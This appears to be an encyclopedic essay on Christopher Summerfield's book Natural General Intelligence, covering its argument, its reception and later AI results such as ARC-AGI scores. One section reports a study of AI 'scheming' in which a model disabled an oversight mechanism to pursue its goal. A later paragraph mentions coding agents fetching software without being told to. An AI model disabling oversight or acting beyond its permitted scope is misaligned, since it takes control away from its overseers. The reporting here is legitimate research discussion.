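# Christopher Summerfield's Natural General Intelligence (Oxford University Press, 2022)

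## The book, its author and its central argument

*Natural General Intelligence* (2022) is an academic book by Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist at the University of Oxford who also worked for many years with the AI company DeepMind. Its subtitle, *How Understanding the Brain Can Help Us Build AI*, summarizes its argument. Many AI researchers want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a machine at least as capable as an educated adult across many tasks, though the field has never agreed on a definition. Summerfield points out that humans and many other animals already have a broad, flexible intelligence, which he calls natural general intelligence. He thinks people trying to build AGI should study how it evolved. Brains prove that thinking machines are possible. They also show which problems intelligence evolved to solve and roughly how it solves them,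 so they can serve as a blueprint for AI.

The book has eight chapters: "Turing's question", "The nature of intelligence", "The language of thought", "The structure of knowledge", "The problem of abstraction", "The value of action", "The control of memory" and "A picture of the mind". In most of them, Summerfield compares work in brain science with work in machine learning and considers how closely the two match. He wanted to help researchers in each field understand the other, because he thought they were curious about each other's work but kept apart by unfamiliar terms and different goals.

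### Publication and reception

Summerfield began writing the book in spring 2021, finished about ten months later and dated his preface 2 March 2022. He could write quickly because he already taught much of the material. According to *How understanding the brain can help us build AI* (2023), a news item from Wadham College, his Oxford college, he meant the book to accompany his undergraduate course, "How to build a brain from scratch".

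*Natural General Intelligence* describes AI as it stood in early 2022, when GPT-3 was still the best-known language model. The book came out on 15 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT, so anything Summerfield has said about chatbots since then is later commentary. Its copyright date is 2023, and citations use both years. In *BI 159 Chris Summerfield* (2023), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, he recalled that around July 2022, when the book was due to go into production, Oxford University Press asked him whether anything needed updating. He replied that he would have to rewrite the whole thing. He settled for replacing the figures that showed what AI image generators could do, because DALL-E 2 and its rivals had made his original examples look weak within months.

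In the preface, Summerfield predicts that many of his claims will be out of date by the time the book is published, but that the underlying questions (what intelligence is made of, and whether AI researchers should look to nature for it) will stay open for a long time. His claims about what AI systems could do in 2021 need to be judged separately from his case for studying brains. They may have expired without weakening that case, although some of his arguments do depend on them.

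Reviewers liked the book. *Choice*, a review magazine for academic libraries, recommended it to students and researchers in psychology, neuroscience, computer science and cognitive science. Tim Scarfe, who hosts the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, called it the best book on AI he had read. TORCH, Oxford's humanities centre, held a panel on it for *Book at Lunchtime*. None of the 47 readers who had rated it on Goodreads gave it fewer than three stars out of five. The cognitive scientist Stefano Palminteri wrote there that it was a useful overview of where his field meets AI, but warned that it assumes some background. Jacob Vorstrup Goldman also enjoyed it but made a more serious objection, arguing that researchers understand neither brains nor neural networks well, so explaining each by the other risks basing one loose theory on another. Much of the praise comes from a podcast host,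 Summerfield's own university and readers who chose the book for pleasure, so it is stronger evidence for the quality of his writing than for his argument.

### Two employers

While writing the book, Summerfield was Professor of Cognitive Neuroscience at Oxford, where his group studies how people learn and make decisions. He was also a research scientist at DeepMind, the London company (part of Google since 2014) behind several of the best-known AI systems of the 2010s. In the preface, he cites his more than ten years of involvement with DeepMind as part of his qualification to write the book.

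He also warns that readers who know machine learning will notice a bias towards DeepMind's work, which he attributes to familiarity and not to any wish to promote the company. That is believable, but a footnote to the same passage raises a larger issue. In it, he notes that DeepMind's founders built the company around the idea that understanding natural intelligence is one promising route to AI, which is very nearly the book's thesis. So when Summerfield weighs how much brain science has to offer AI, he is assessing the idea his employer was founded on, often with his colleagues' results as the evidence. For instance, his illustration of learning from raw pixels comes from a 2018 paper by Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind.

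Oxford University Press, which published the book, is a department of the university that employs Summerfield. It also published *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines more intelligent than people might be the last challenge humanity ever faces. Summerfield quotes that warning in his first chapter, alongside the view of another Oxford philosopher, Luciano Floridi, that true AI is "utterly implausible", but does not side with either of them.

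In the preface, Summerfield also concedes that he favours vision over the other senses, has no coherent account of emotion, says little about the psychology of language, and never mentions the cerebellum, a brain structure that helps coordinate movement. Most of these are ordinary limits of a one-volume survey. The thin treatment of language has aged worst, because language models became the centre of AI research almost as soon as the book was out.

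Summerfield left DeepMind in 2023, although the author page of his later publisher, Penguin Random House (*Christopher Summerfield*), still places him there. Early in 2024 he became a Research Director at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, announced in the institute's *Third progress report* (2024) that Summerfield would lead its work on societal impacts, which means measuring how AI systems affect the people and societies that use them. He remains a professor at Oxford, and the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium* for 2026–27 lists him as Research Director at the AI Security Institute.

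A good example of the newer work is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), on which Summerfield is the last-named author. In its four experiments, covering almost 19,000 conversations, AI systems changed people's minds more reliably than professional canvassers and championship debaters did, even when the experts picked their own topics and stood to win £1,000. After coaching, the experts could match the AI, but only when the researchers restricted it to human typing speeds and message lengths.

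In 2025 Summerfield published *These Strange New Minds*, his first book for general readers, about large language models. It covers much of what *Natural General Intelligence* left out. Booklist's *Book Review* (2025) praised it as one of the most balanced assessments of current AI.

### Brains as a blueprint

Summerfield starts from Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in which Turing asked whether machines could think. Summerfield says the question, taken naively, has a trivial answer, because brains are machines that think. He reads Turing as asking the more practical question of whether, and how, anyone can build a digital computer that thinks in ways we could not tell apart from a person's.

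The parts of Summerfield's case for studying brains differ considerably in strength. Brains are an existence proof of intelligent machines, which is hard to deny if one accepts that a brain is a kind of machine. But an existence proof does not show how to build one, and it is compatible with the view, common among machine learning researchers, that studying brains has always been a distraction. So Summerfield also needs to claim that biology narrows the search. Animals had to find food, remember where they had been and cope with unfamiliar situations, and evolution produced workable solutions. Knowing these problems gives a designer a better idea of what to build and test, and also knowing roughly what the solutions look like can help avoid some dead ends. The word "blueprint" refers to this last claim, which is the most ambitious and the one that later progress in AI can support or undermine.

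In the preface, Summerfield describes a minor culture war over whether AI needs biology, and promises to take both sides seriously. He told Brain Inspired after publication that he had not set out to champion one viewpoint, and that his own opinion is usually about where each camp misses the other's point. He also said that no single way of building AI is right, because the best approach depends on what one is trying to build. This limits the case for using the brain as a blueprint. The brain may be little help in building a machine that predicts how proteins fold, and is most useful as a blueprint to someone who wants a machine that can do the range of things people and animals do.

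### Neural networks and deep learning

The comparison between brains and machines rests largely on the neural network, a program that learns to turn one kind of data into another, such as the pixels of a photograph into a name. It consists of layers of simple units, each a crude imitation of a neuron. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by the strength (or "weight") of the connection it came through, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. One common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

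Suppose a unit receives the numbers 2 and 1 through connections with weights of 0.5 and −3. The total is 1 − 3 = −2, so the unit outputs 0. If the second weight changes to −0.5, the total becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the unit outputs 0.5. Without the function that turns negative totals into 0, or a similar one, many layers could do no more than a single layer.

A neural network learns by changing its weights. Given an example, an untrained network produces an answer, usually a bad one. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards from the error, calculates how a slight change in each weight would have affected it, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network gets good at the task. Deep learning is this kind of training in networks with many layers. Nobody has to define a face or a handwritten 4 for the network, and in theory a big enough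 network with enough data can learn any fixed mapping from inputs to outputs.

The idea came from the study of brains. In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts wanted to know how networks of neurons could carry out simple logic. In the 1980s and 1990s, Summerfield recounts, mostly psychologists explored neural networks, using them as theories of how children develop. Like children, the networks improved in bursts with long plateaus between them. They also overgeneralised early on, for instance classing worms as having bones because worms are animals.

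### What AI researchers attempt and neuroscientists avoid

Summerfield criticises his own profession, arguing that neither neuroscience nor psychology has anything like the theory of natural selection to organise its research. Neuroscientists, he says, divide the brain up, with one laboratory studying how flies smell and another how rats find their way around. Psychologists have been more willing to propose grand theories, but he finds none of them adequate. Behaviourism, which explains behaviour by reward and trial and error, cannot account for learning by imitation or instruction. Connectionism, which explains it by learning in neural networks, struggles to explain how new knowledge connects with old.

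Summerfield thinks that general theories are instead starting to come out of AI laboratories, because someone who builds a whole agent cannot study memory and leave perception to a colleague. The agent fails if any one part fails. He then names three things that AI researchers routinely attempt and neuroscientists have mostly not attempted: end-to-end learning, scale and what he calls untethering. His example for all three is a standard laboratory game, the bandit task, in which a volunteer repeatedly chooses between virtual slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out with unknown probabilities. Neuroscientists treat the task as a simplified version of an animal foraging for food.

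A typical psychological model of this game is very small. It keeps a running estimate V of what each machine is worth and corrects the estimate after every play:

new V = V + a × (reward − V)

Here a is the learning rate. If a machine's estimate is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2 and the machine pays out 1, the estimate rises to 0.6. If it then pays nothing, the estimate falls to 0.48. A second formula turns the estimates into choices:

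probability of choosing left = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (V_left − V_right)))

The slope, b, determines how strongly the model favours the better machine. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, the model chooses the better machine about 62% of the time if the slope is 5, and about 88% of the time if it is 20. The researcher looks for the values of a and b that best match a volunteer's choices.

**End-to-end learning** means that a system learns everything from raw input. In the small model, the researcher has already specified that the world contains two slot machines and two possible actions. An AI agent that plays the same game from the pixels on a screen must learn that the slot machines matter before it can learn what they are worth. This is why it is AI researchers who have had to study how useful internal representations form.

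**Scale** is the size and messiness of the problem. The small model has a handful of states and two or three adjustable numbers, while even a simple neural network has hundreds of units and thousands of weights. A neuroscientist may ask volunteers whether a striped pattern is on the left or right of a screen, whereas AI researchers train their systems on photographs from the internet, the text of Wikipedia or millions of recorded board games. Summerfield complains that neuroscientists mostly ignore whether their findings would hold in such rich settings.

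**Untethering** means running a model without a person's choices to follow. When psychologists fit the small model to a volunteer, they feed it the volunteer's actual choices. If she picks the left machine and wins when the model would have gone right, the model still learns from her win on the left, so its mistake doesn't affect what it sees in the next round. An AI agent must learn from the results of its own choices. If it gives up on the better machine after a few unlucky plays, it may never gather the evidence that would correct it. A model can therefore fit human data closely and still play badly on its own.

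To show what this way of working can produce, Summerfield describes a 2018 agent by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that learned to drive a racing car in a video game. One part compresses what the agent sees, another predicts what will come next, and a third uses both to choose an action. Perception, memory and control have to work together to keep the car on the track. Summerfield sees in systems like this the beginnings of an integrated theory of what intelligence requires, in the form of specifications for memory, attention, perception, compression and planning, though so far these are closer to a list of components than to a theory.

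Large models also have a drawback, which Summerfield acknowledged in the Brain Inspired interview when he mentioned the debate over what counts as an explanation of a neural system if the model has a hundred million parameters. The two-number model of the bandit task is crude, but a psychologist can use it to show that one volunteer learns faster than another. A large network might play the game far better without helping her understand the volunteer. All three challenges are lessons that neuroscientists could take from AI, whereas the book's subtitle is about how the brain can help people build AI. Summerfield considers AI's influence on neuroscience the less controversial of the two. To show that brains can help people build AI, he has to say what brains have that the machines of 2021 lacked, and that depends on what he thinks general intelligence is.

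## What the book means by general intelligence

In the first chapter of *Natural General Intelligence*, Summerfield writes that nobody can yet build a brain with "the intellectual versatility of a hamster". A hamster uses one small brain to find food, learn its way around and deal with surprises. In the 1950s many people believed that building a computer that could beat the best human chess players would more or less solve AI. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the chess program on a cheap phone can now beat any grandmaster. But a chess engine only plays chess, so Summerfield classes it with the fishing rod and the slide rule, as a tool for one job.

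### Narrow tasks and the AI effect

Researchers call such systems narrow AI. Summerfield considers a self-driving car narrow too, however well it handles rush-hour traffic. A general AI could in theory master any task, much as a child can grow up to be a hockey player or an astronaut with the same kind of brain.

Tasks tend to stop counting as signs of intelligence once a machine can do them, which researchers call the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, described a chorus of critics who responded to each success, such as a program that played good checkers, by saying "that's not thinking". Summerfield explains this charitably, by distinguishing the task from what he calls a meta-goal, the ability to solve different tasks that nobody has specified yet. Engineers building a narrow system want it only to do the task, but when they want general intelligence, the task stands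 in for the meta-goal. Deep Blue, for example, achieved its goal in chess but disappointed people who had hoped for the meta-goal.

Someone trying to build a general agent has to choose training tasks that will prepare it for unknown ones. Some researchers call this challenge "the problem problem". There is no agreed list of what the agent should eventually be able to do. Summerfield wonders whether it should speak all 7,000 of the world's languages, make a documentary about the history of medicine, or canoe alone across the Atlantic.

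Without such a list, Bostrom and Floridi can accept the same evidence and draw opposite conclusions. Summerfield takes Bostrom to hold that a generally intelligent agent is just one that can solve lots of narrow problems, in which case every solved problem brings AGI closer. Floridi thinks general intelligence needs some further versatility that narrow training doesn't provide, so he can accept every success without concluding that AGI is closer. One sceptic whom Summerfield quotes compares trying to reach AGI by solving narrow problems to climbing a tree to get to the moon.

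This simplifies Bostrom a little. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart point out in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that he denies a machine needs "general" intelligence to match or outclass people, and that he takes no view on what mix of abilities would be enough. Since Floridi wrote, engineers have built very capable language models without first understanding the brain. This weakens his argument that they have no idea how to begin on true AI, partly because people understand so little about their own brains.

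Computer scientists disagreed just as widely. In 2012 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave general AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2050, while Michael Littman of Brown University gave it 10%. About half of the AI researchers in a large survey published in 2018 expected it by around 2050.

### Good at everything

Chapter 2 opens with what Summerfield calls the polymathic principle, the idea that a generally intelligent individual is "good at everything". Psychologists have held versions of it for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman suggested that a single general factor, usually called g, contributes to all intellectual tasks. According to Wolfram Science's *Defining intelligence*, the nature of g was never very clear, but psychologists thought they could infer its value from puzzles involving numbers, words and pictures.

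The evidence for g is that people who do well on some tests usually do well on others. Psychologists analyse these correlations with factor analysis, a way of finding a few hidden variables that could account for many test scores. But as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain, showing that one common cause could produce the pattern does not rule out other causes. For instance, children at better schools might score higher in both arithmetic and vocabulary without any single mental capacity behind the two. The psychologist Edwin Boring pointed out another problem, circularity, in 1923. If researchers can only validate intelligence tests against other intelligence tests, "intelligence" ends up meaning whatever the tests measure.

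Summerfield also told Brain Inspired that he had doubts about using the word "intelligence" in his title, because people have used it to rank one another and some of the earliest tests served eugenic theories about who should be allowed to have children. He thinks Western academics often failed to recognise competence in other cultures because it didn't look like their own. But he accepts that intelligence testing has taught psychologists something about how mental abilities fit together.

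Whatever g turns out to be, the correlations help explain why chess misled people. Among humans, being good at one demanding task is some evidence of being good at others. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* raises the question of whether this has to be true of machines. Chess engines show that it doesn't, so a test result may be almost no evidence of a machine's wider abilities, even when the same result would be evidence of a person's.

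Summerfield also doubts that tests and feats of intellect are the right place to look for general intelligence in people. Under the heading "Lab smarts and street smarts", he contrasts the talents of chess grandmasters and Nobel laureates with everyday competence, such as washing, finding one's way around the neighbourhood, raising children and managing the household's money. Hardly anyone is a polymath in the usual sense, but most people can do a very wide range of ordinary things.

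The chapter's "Swiss cheese critique" is that AI systems can be very capable and still have unexpected gaps in their abilities. An examiner who has just heard a student explain calculus doesn't check that she can add, because people who have the harder skill normally have the easier one too. That inference can fail with a machine. How much this matters is debatable. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from February 2026, argues that surprising errors do not by themselves disprove general intelligence, even in a system with superhuman abilities. People make surprising errors too, such as when they experience visual illusions or false memories. The more practical worry is that nobody knows what a machine will fail at next.

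Developers can train a system on each failure they find, but a developer who trains a model to pass a particular test learns less from its passing. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. The law came up in a summary of the chapter that Tim Scarfe read out for MLST's *#104* (2023), an episode of Machine Learning Street Talk.

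### Legg and Hutter's measure

A precise definition might settle some of this. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered more than 70 informal ones. They boiled the common ideas down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in a companion paper, *Universal Intelligence*, they turned this into a formula:

intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

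V is the score, from 0 to 1, that the agent can expect in an environment. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that could simulate it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. This weighting keeps the total finite and reflects Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

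Suppose there are only two environments, with K = 1 and K = 3, which have weights of 1/2 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the other gets 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. An all-rounder that scores 0.6 in both gets 0.3 + 0.075 = 0.375. It would have to score 0.8 in both to match the specialist.

The specialist scores higher than the all-rounder, which is odd for a measure of general intelligence. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* separates generality from ability. It defines a general agent as one with similar success across a wide range of tasks, whether it does well or badly at them. By that definition, the all-rounder is perfectly general and the specialist isn't general at all.

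The example exaggerates the problem. The full sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and an agent has to work out which one it is in, so a chess engine would fail almost everywhere. But the weights still depend only on how long a description each environment needs. A field with seeds, burrows and owls presumably needs a far longer description than a game of chess against a simple opponent. If the difference were 100 bits, the same score would count 2^100 times as much at the chessboard as in the field, and the hamster would get almost no credit for what it is good at. The measure also can't be applied exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment.

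Paul Middlebrooks, host of the Brain Inspired podcast, suggested adding a footnote to Legg and Hutter's definition: "given the particular set of problems" that the agent faces. Summerfield agreed. With this change, each kind of agent is judged by the problems it faces instead of on one scale for all agents.

### A body and a social life

In that interview Summerfield argued that human intelligence depends on how people interact with the world physically and socially. Recognising an object, for instance, involves being able to pick it up as well as name it. Few engineers want to build a machine with a human body, and fewer want to give it a human social life. Without these, he said, its intelligence will differ from ours. He thinks people are too quick to call an AI stupid for not understanding something humans do, when it has never been to a dinner party or the opera and has no reason to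 understand it.

Summerfield took the comparison with animals from the primatologist Frans de Waal, whose book *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* argues that animals are very clever, but not on our terms. *On the absurdity of g*, a 2016 blog post, quotes a passage in which de Waal asks how likely it is that all of nature's richness fits on a single dimension. An octopus has eight arms, each with its own nerve supply, and a bat catches flying insects by listening for echoes. De Waal sees no sense in ranking either against people on one scale.

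This is a good argument against calling octopuses stupid, but it weakens the hamster comparison. If each creature's intelligence is relative to its own problems, a machine that lacks a hamster's abilities may not need them. The comparison makes more sense as a point about flexibility, since a hamster can cope with many different problems in its own life and a chess engine has only one.

Even then, people seem able to solve problems their ancestors never faced. If Anyone Builds It's *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* points out that humans reached the deep ocean and learned to fly, although evolution never selected their ancestors for either. This suggests that "general" can mean more than well suited to a particular way of life. It doesn't mean that human intelligence is universal, since no unaided person can play chess as well as the best programs.

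### Lessons from ape language

While De Waal warns against underestimating other minds, Summerfield and 11 colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warned in 2025 against overestimating them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

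Early attempts to teach apes sign language looked promising. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. A gorilla called Koko learned more than 1,000. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to get similar results with a chimpanzee called Nim. He recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers, counted what he signed, and found from the videos that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, with little or no grammar. Terrace proposed that the chimps had learned to keep signing until someone gave them what they wanted. Funding for the research collapsed after he published his findings.

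Summerfield and colleagues blame the failure on hype, researchers' attachment to their animals, reliance on anecdotes without proper controls, and the lack of a theory of what would count as language. They see similar habits in research on scheming. In one experiment they describe, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then let it discover that its developers had a different goal. Some models would disable an oversight mechanism. This shows that a model can do such a thing, which Summerfield and colleagues call a capability. It is weaker evidence of a propensity to do it without such strong instructions to put its goal first.

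The authors do not dismiss scheming, and say they want better experiments because the risk is serious. Their analogy with ape-language research supports only that call for better experiments. The apes never learned human language, whereas language models did, as the authors point out. Bad methods can leave a true claim without good evidence, as well as lead researchers to believe a false one.

### What AI is for

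Summerfield argues that studying natural intelligence could lead to more "useful" and "effective" AI, but in *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that he never explains what those words mean, or for whom the AI would be useful. They think any definition of AGI involves choices about what is worth building, and that writers often present these choices as technical matters. For example, taking polymathic ability as the goal assumes that people should want polymathic machines.

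In his first chapter, Summerfield complains that researchers don't talk enough about why anyone should build general AI. He calls the promises by DeepMind and OpenAI to benefit humanity well-intentioned but somewhat vague. He later joked on the Brain Inspired podcast that there were already 8 billion humans, so recreating one was an odd goal.

These remarks strengthen the criticism. If the right design depends on the purpose, as Summerfield says, then so does the value of copying brains, and "useful" means little until someone says what the purpose is. He can fairly reply that a neuroscientist has no special authority to choose the purpose, and that he explicitly put AI's effects on society outside the book's scope, but he still asks companies a question that he leaves open himself.

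### Is AGI already here?

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI systems already have general intelligence. Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarised the article for philosophers, who objected to much of it in the comments.

Chen and his co-authors start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They want to judge machines' intelligence the way people judge one another's, from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. They say current language models surpass what we ask of individual humans. They reply, in effect, to the Swiss cheese critique that people also make confident mistakes. They answer those who think intelligence needs a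 body by saying that we would consider an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio.

Daniel Story pointed out that that answer is inconsistent, because the authors define general intelligence by what humans can do but call it human-centred bias when critics include the human tasks that need a body. Will Conner thought they had dismissed agency too quickly. On one plausible view, a general intelligence has to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. The authors compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when consulted, but this comparison doesn't show that the view is wrong.

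Tim Maudlin criticised the reliance on behaviour. A gigantic look-up table could in principle hold a good reply to every possible typed question, but nobody would call the table intelligent. When we infer intelligence from what a person says, we also rely on knowing that a human brain produced it. The look-up table example shows that behaviour can't define intelligence. The example is less helpful for judging real systems, since nobody could build such a table or fill it with answers that no one has yet found.

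AI systems have produced such answers. In 2023 FunSearch, a DeepMind system built around a language model, improved on the best known solutions to the cap set problem, a long-standing puzzle about how many points fit in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The hamster claim, though, depends more on the range of tasks a system can do than on the difficulty of any one task. A single language model can now translate, write computer programs and hold a conversation on almost any subject. Summerfield and colleagues mention coding agents that download software they need without being told to and without supervision. A chess engine can do none of this. As a claim about intellectual versatility, Summerfield's comparison was reasonable in early 2022 and is now out of date.

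Chen and his co-authors accept that language models still make things up, though less often than they used to. One commenter on Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor could say roughly where her own knowledge runs out, whereas a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. Another, David Duffy, pointed out that models trained mainly on text did poorly at spatial reasoning, which animals and infants manage without language. A hamster does something close to this when it learns its way around. Duffy thought the weakness might be as temporary as chatbots' earlier trouble with arithmetic, since developers were already training models on images as well as text.

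Someone defending the hamster could also say that it has to run, dig and hide, and that a language model does none of these. Summerfield was already tying intelligence to bodies in January 2023, before any of these results. He therefore did not invent the requirement to rescue his claim, though bringing it up after machines have done so much else might look like another case of the AI effect.

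## Concepts and abstraction: where the book saw deep learning's limits

People and animals cope with new situations partly by reusing what they already know. Someone who knows the words "purple" and "cow" can picture a purple cow without having seen one. In chapters 3 to 5 and 8 of *Natural General Intelligence*, Summerfield considers how a brain or a machine could do this. Researchers have argued for decades about whether a neural network needs built-in symbols or rules to recombine concepts reliably, or can learn the necessary structure from data.

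### Symbols and inductive biases

Symbolic AI programs apply explicit rules to discrete symbols. A program that stores "dogs chase cats" as a verb with two slots can swap the contents of the slots to get "cats chase dogs". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic in the same way. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) explain in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that it would be odd to meet a person who understood one of those sentences but not the other. Nothing in the neural networks of the 1980s guaranteed that they would be systematic, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the networks were not viable models of the mind. Critics replied that some networks were more systematic, and people less systematic, than Fodor and Pylyshyn had claimed.

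The book's third chapter, "The language of thought", shares its name with the theory that people think in an inner symbolic language. The theory still has defenders, including Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, who surveyed evidence from five branches of psychology and concluded that representations of this kind occur routinely.

Summerfield complained on the Brain Inspired podcast that people who want built-in symbols rarely ask whether the same structure would emerge from training. When a network does learn to follow rules, they could take this as evidence that rules matter. Instead, he said, they collect cases where networks fail, like the gaps behind the Swiss cheese critique. Engineers dismiss cognitive science because their own models work.

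Summerfield thinks both sides are really arguing about inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some solutions before it sees any data. In an example from Griffiths and colleagues, a learner is told that the string "1,2 → 3" is valid and has to guess another. One learner might guess "3,4 → 5", assuming that the numbers count upwards. Another might guess "3,4 → 3", assuming that valid strings share characters with the example. Both guesses fit the evidence, so the choice between them depends only on the learner's bias.

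Every network has biases. Summerfield agrees with Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, that finding better ones is a machine learning researcher's everyday work. The best biases depend on the world the system has to deal with. A system for the natural world needs looser assumptions than one built for a single task, but it can still rely on some regularities. For instance, recent events usually matter more than distant ones, so it helps to have separate memory systems for the two.

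This diagnosis is fair, but it doesn't settle the argument, because someone who favours symbols can accept it and reply that symbols are the bias that suits our world. To settle it, researchers have to train networks without built-in symbols and test how far their knowledge generalises.

### Training networks on an IQ test

Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), a team at DeepMind, did this in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*. They modelled their puzzles on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with one missing, and the solver picks it from eight options. Random guessing scores 12.5% on average.

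A computer program generated the puzzles from rules that each combined a relation, a type of object and an attribute. The rule "progression, shape, colour", for example, means that the shapes get steadily darker or lighter across the grid. Each puzzle followed one to four rules, and many contained irrelevant variation as a distraction. The team made 1.2 million puzzles for training and 200,000 for testing.

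Ordinary image-recognition networks did badly, with the best scoring 42.0%. One that received only the eight options, without the puzzle, still scored 22.4%. Barrett and colleagues then designed a network that compares the pictures in pairs and gives each option a score. It got 62.6%, and 78.3% on puzzles without distractions.

They also controlled exactly how the test puzzles differed from the training puzzles. The table's middle column gives the new network's accuracy on unseen puzzles of the kind it had trained on.

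| What was new in the test | Puzzles like those in training | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Only the particular pictures | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Shades or sizes in between the familiar ones | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Familiar rules in unfamiliar pairs | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Rules about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Shades or sizes beyond the training range | 69.3% | 17.2% |

The network did fairly well on values between those it had trained on, and kept some of its ability when familiar rules came in new pairs. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when the shades or sizes were outside the range it had trained on. It did no better than guessing on rules about the colour of shapes, although it had learned rules about the colour of lines. Barrett and colleagues thought a person who could apply a rule to the colour of lines would almost certainly be able to apply it to the colour of shapes.

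Training the network to name the rules as well as solve the puzzles raised its score on unfamiliar pairs from 41.9% to 56.3%. This somewhat supports the symbolic side, though the symbols were part of the training, not the network's architecture. The added training didn't help on puzzles outside the training range, where accuracy fell slightly to 15.5%.

The failure beyond the training range may have had little to do with reasoning. The team pointed out that the network may have failed to perceive shades and sizes that weren't in its training data. The experiment also lacks a proper human comparison. In informal trials, well-practised people could score above 80%, while newcomers often couldn't answer all the questions.

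Still, the problem persisted for years. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022), a survey that came out just before Summerfield finished his book, describes a later network that was nearly perfect on the basic test but failed completely beyond the training range, so sceptics about deep learning had good evidence at that point.

### Abstract reasoning tests in 2026

The ARC-AGI series, devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, is now the best-known set of tests of this kind. In the first two versions, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal.

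AI systems have now largely solved these too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams scored above 85% on the private test for ARC-AGI-2 in that year's competition. The best scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. *Tycho* (2026), a paper on one system for playing the games, reports that leading models scored 0.51% when ARC-AGI-3 was released, while people scored 100%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% in a different set-up. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100%.

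The two set-ups differ mainly in what the model can remember. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the other preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. So poor memory, rather than an inability to work out rules, caused some of the low scores on ARC-AGI-3.

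Barrett's team knew exactly what their network had trained on, whereas today's models have learned from enormous amounts of varied data. The ARC results therefore show that AI can now work out unfamiliar abstract rules, but not that a small network trained only on Barrett's puzzles would do any better today. They also aren't clear evidence that learning works better than symbols, since *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a March 2026 survey, found that the best approaches combined learned representations with explicit composition and search.

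### Learning "three" by looking and reaching

Summerfield has his own theory of where abstraction comes from. He set it out in 2020 with Fabrice Luyckx and Hannah Sheahan, in a paper on the parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain. They suggested that deep learning models were bad at understanding whole scenes because the models lacked a function that this region performs.

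His usual example is the concept of three. Someone who understands it can look at three unfamiliar objects and know that there are three. A standard network learns statistical links between images and answers, so it can get the number wrong when the objects are unfamiliar. Summerfield's solution is to give the network the agent's own movements as an input. To look at three objects one by one, or to pick them up, an agent has to move its eyes or hand to three places, and those places are the same whatever is in them. By tracking its movements, the agent can learn a code for space and then count places without recognising the objects in them.

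Primate brains have something like this division of labour. The ventral stream, a lower route from the visual areas, mostly deals with what things are. The dorsal stream, an upper route to the parietal cortex, deals with where they are. With ten objects and ten places, a brain would need 100 codes to cover every combination, but only 20 if it coded objects and places separately. Separate codes would also let it represent a familiar object somewhere the object had never appeared.

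But separate lists don't record which thing is where. "Cat, dog, left, right" fits both a cat to the left of a dog and a dog to the left of a cat. One remedy is to view a scene one glance at a time, so that each glance pairs a thing with a place.

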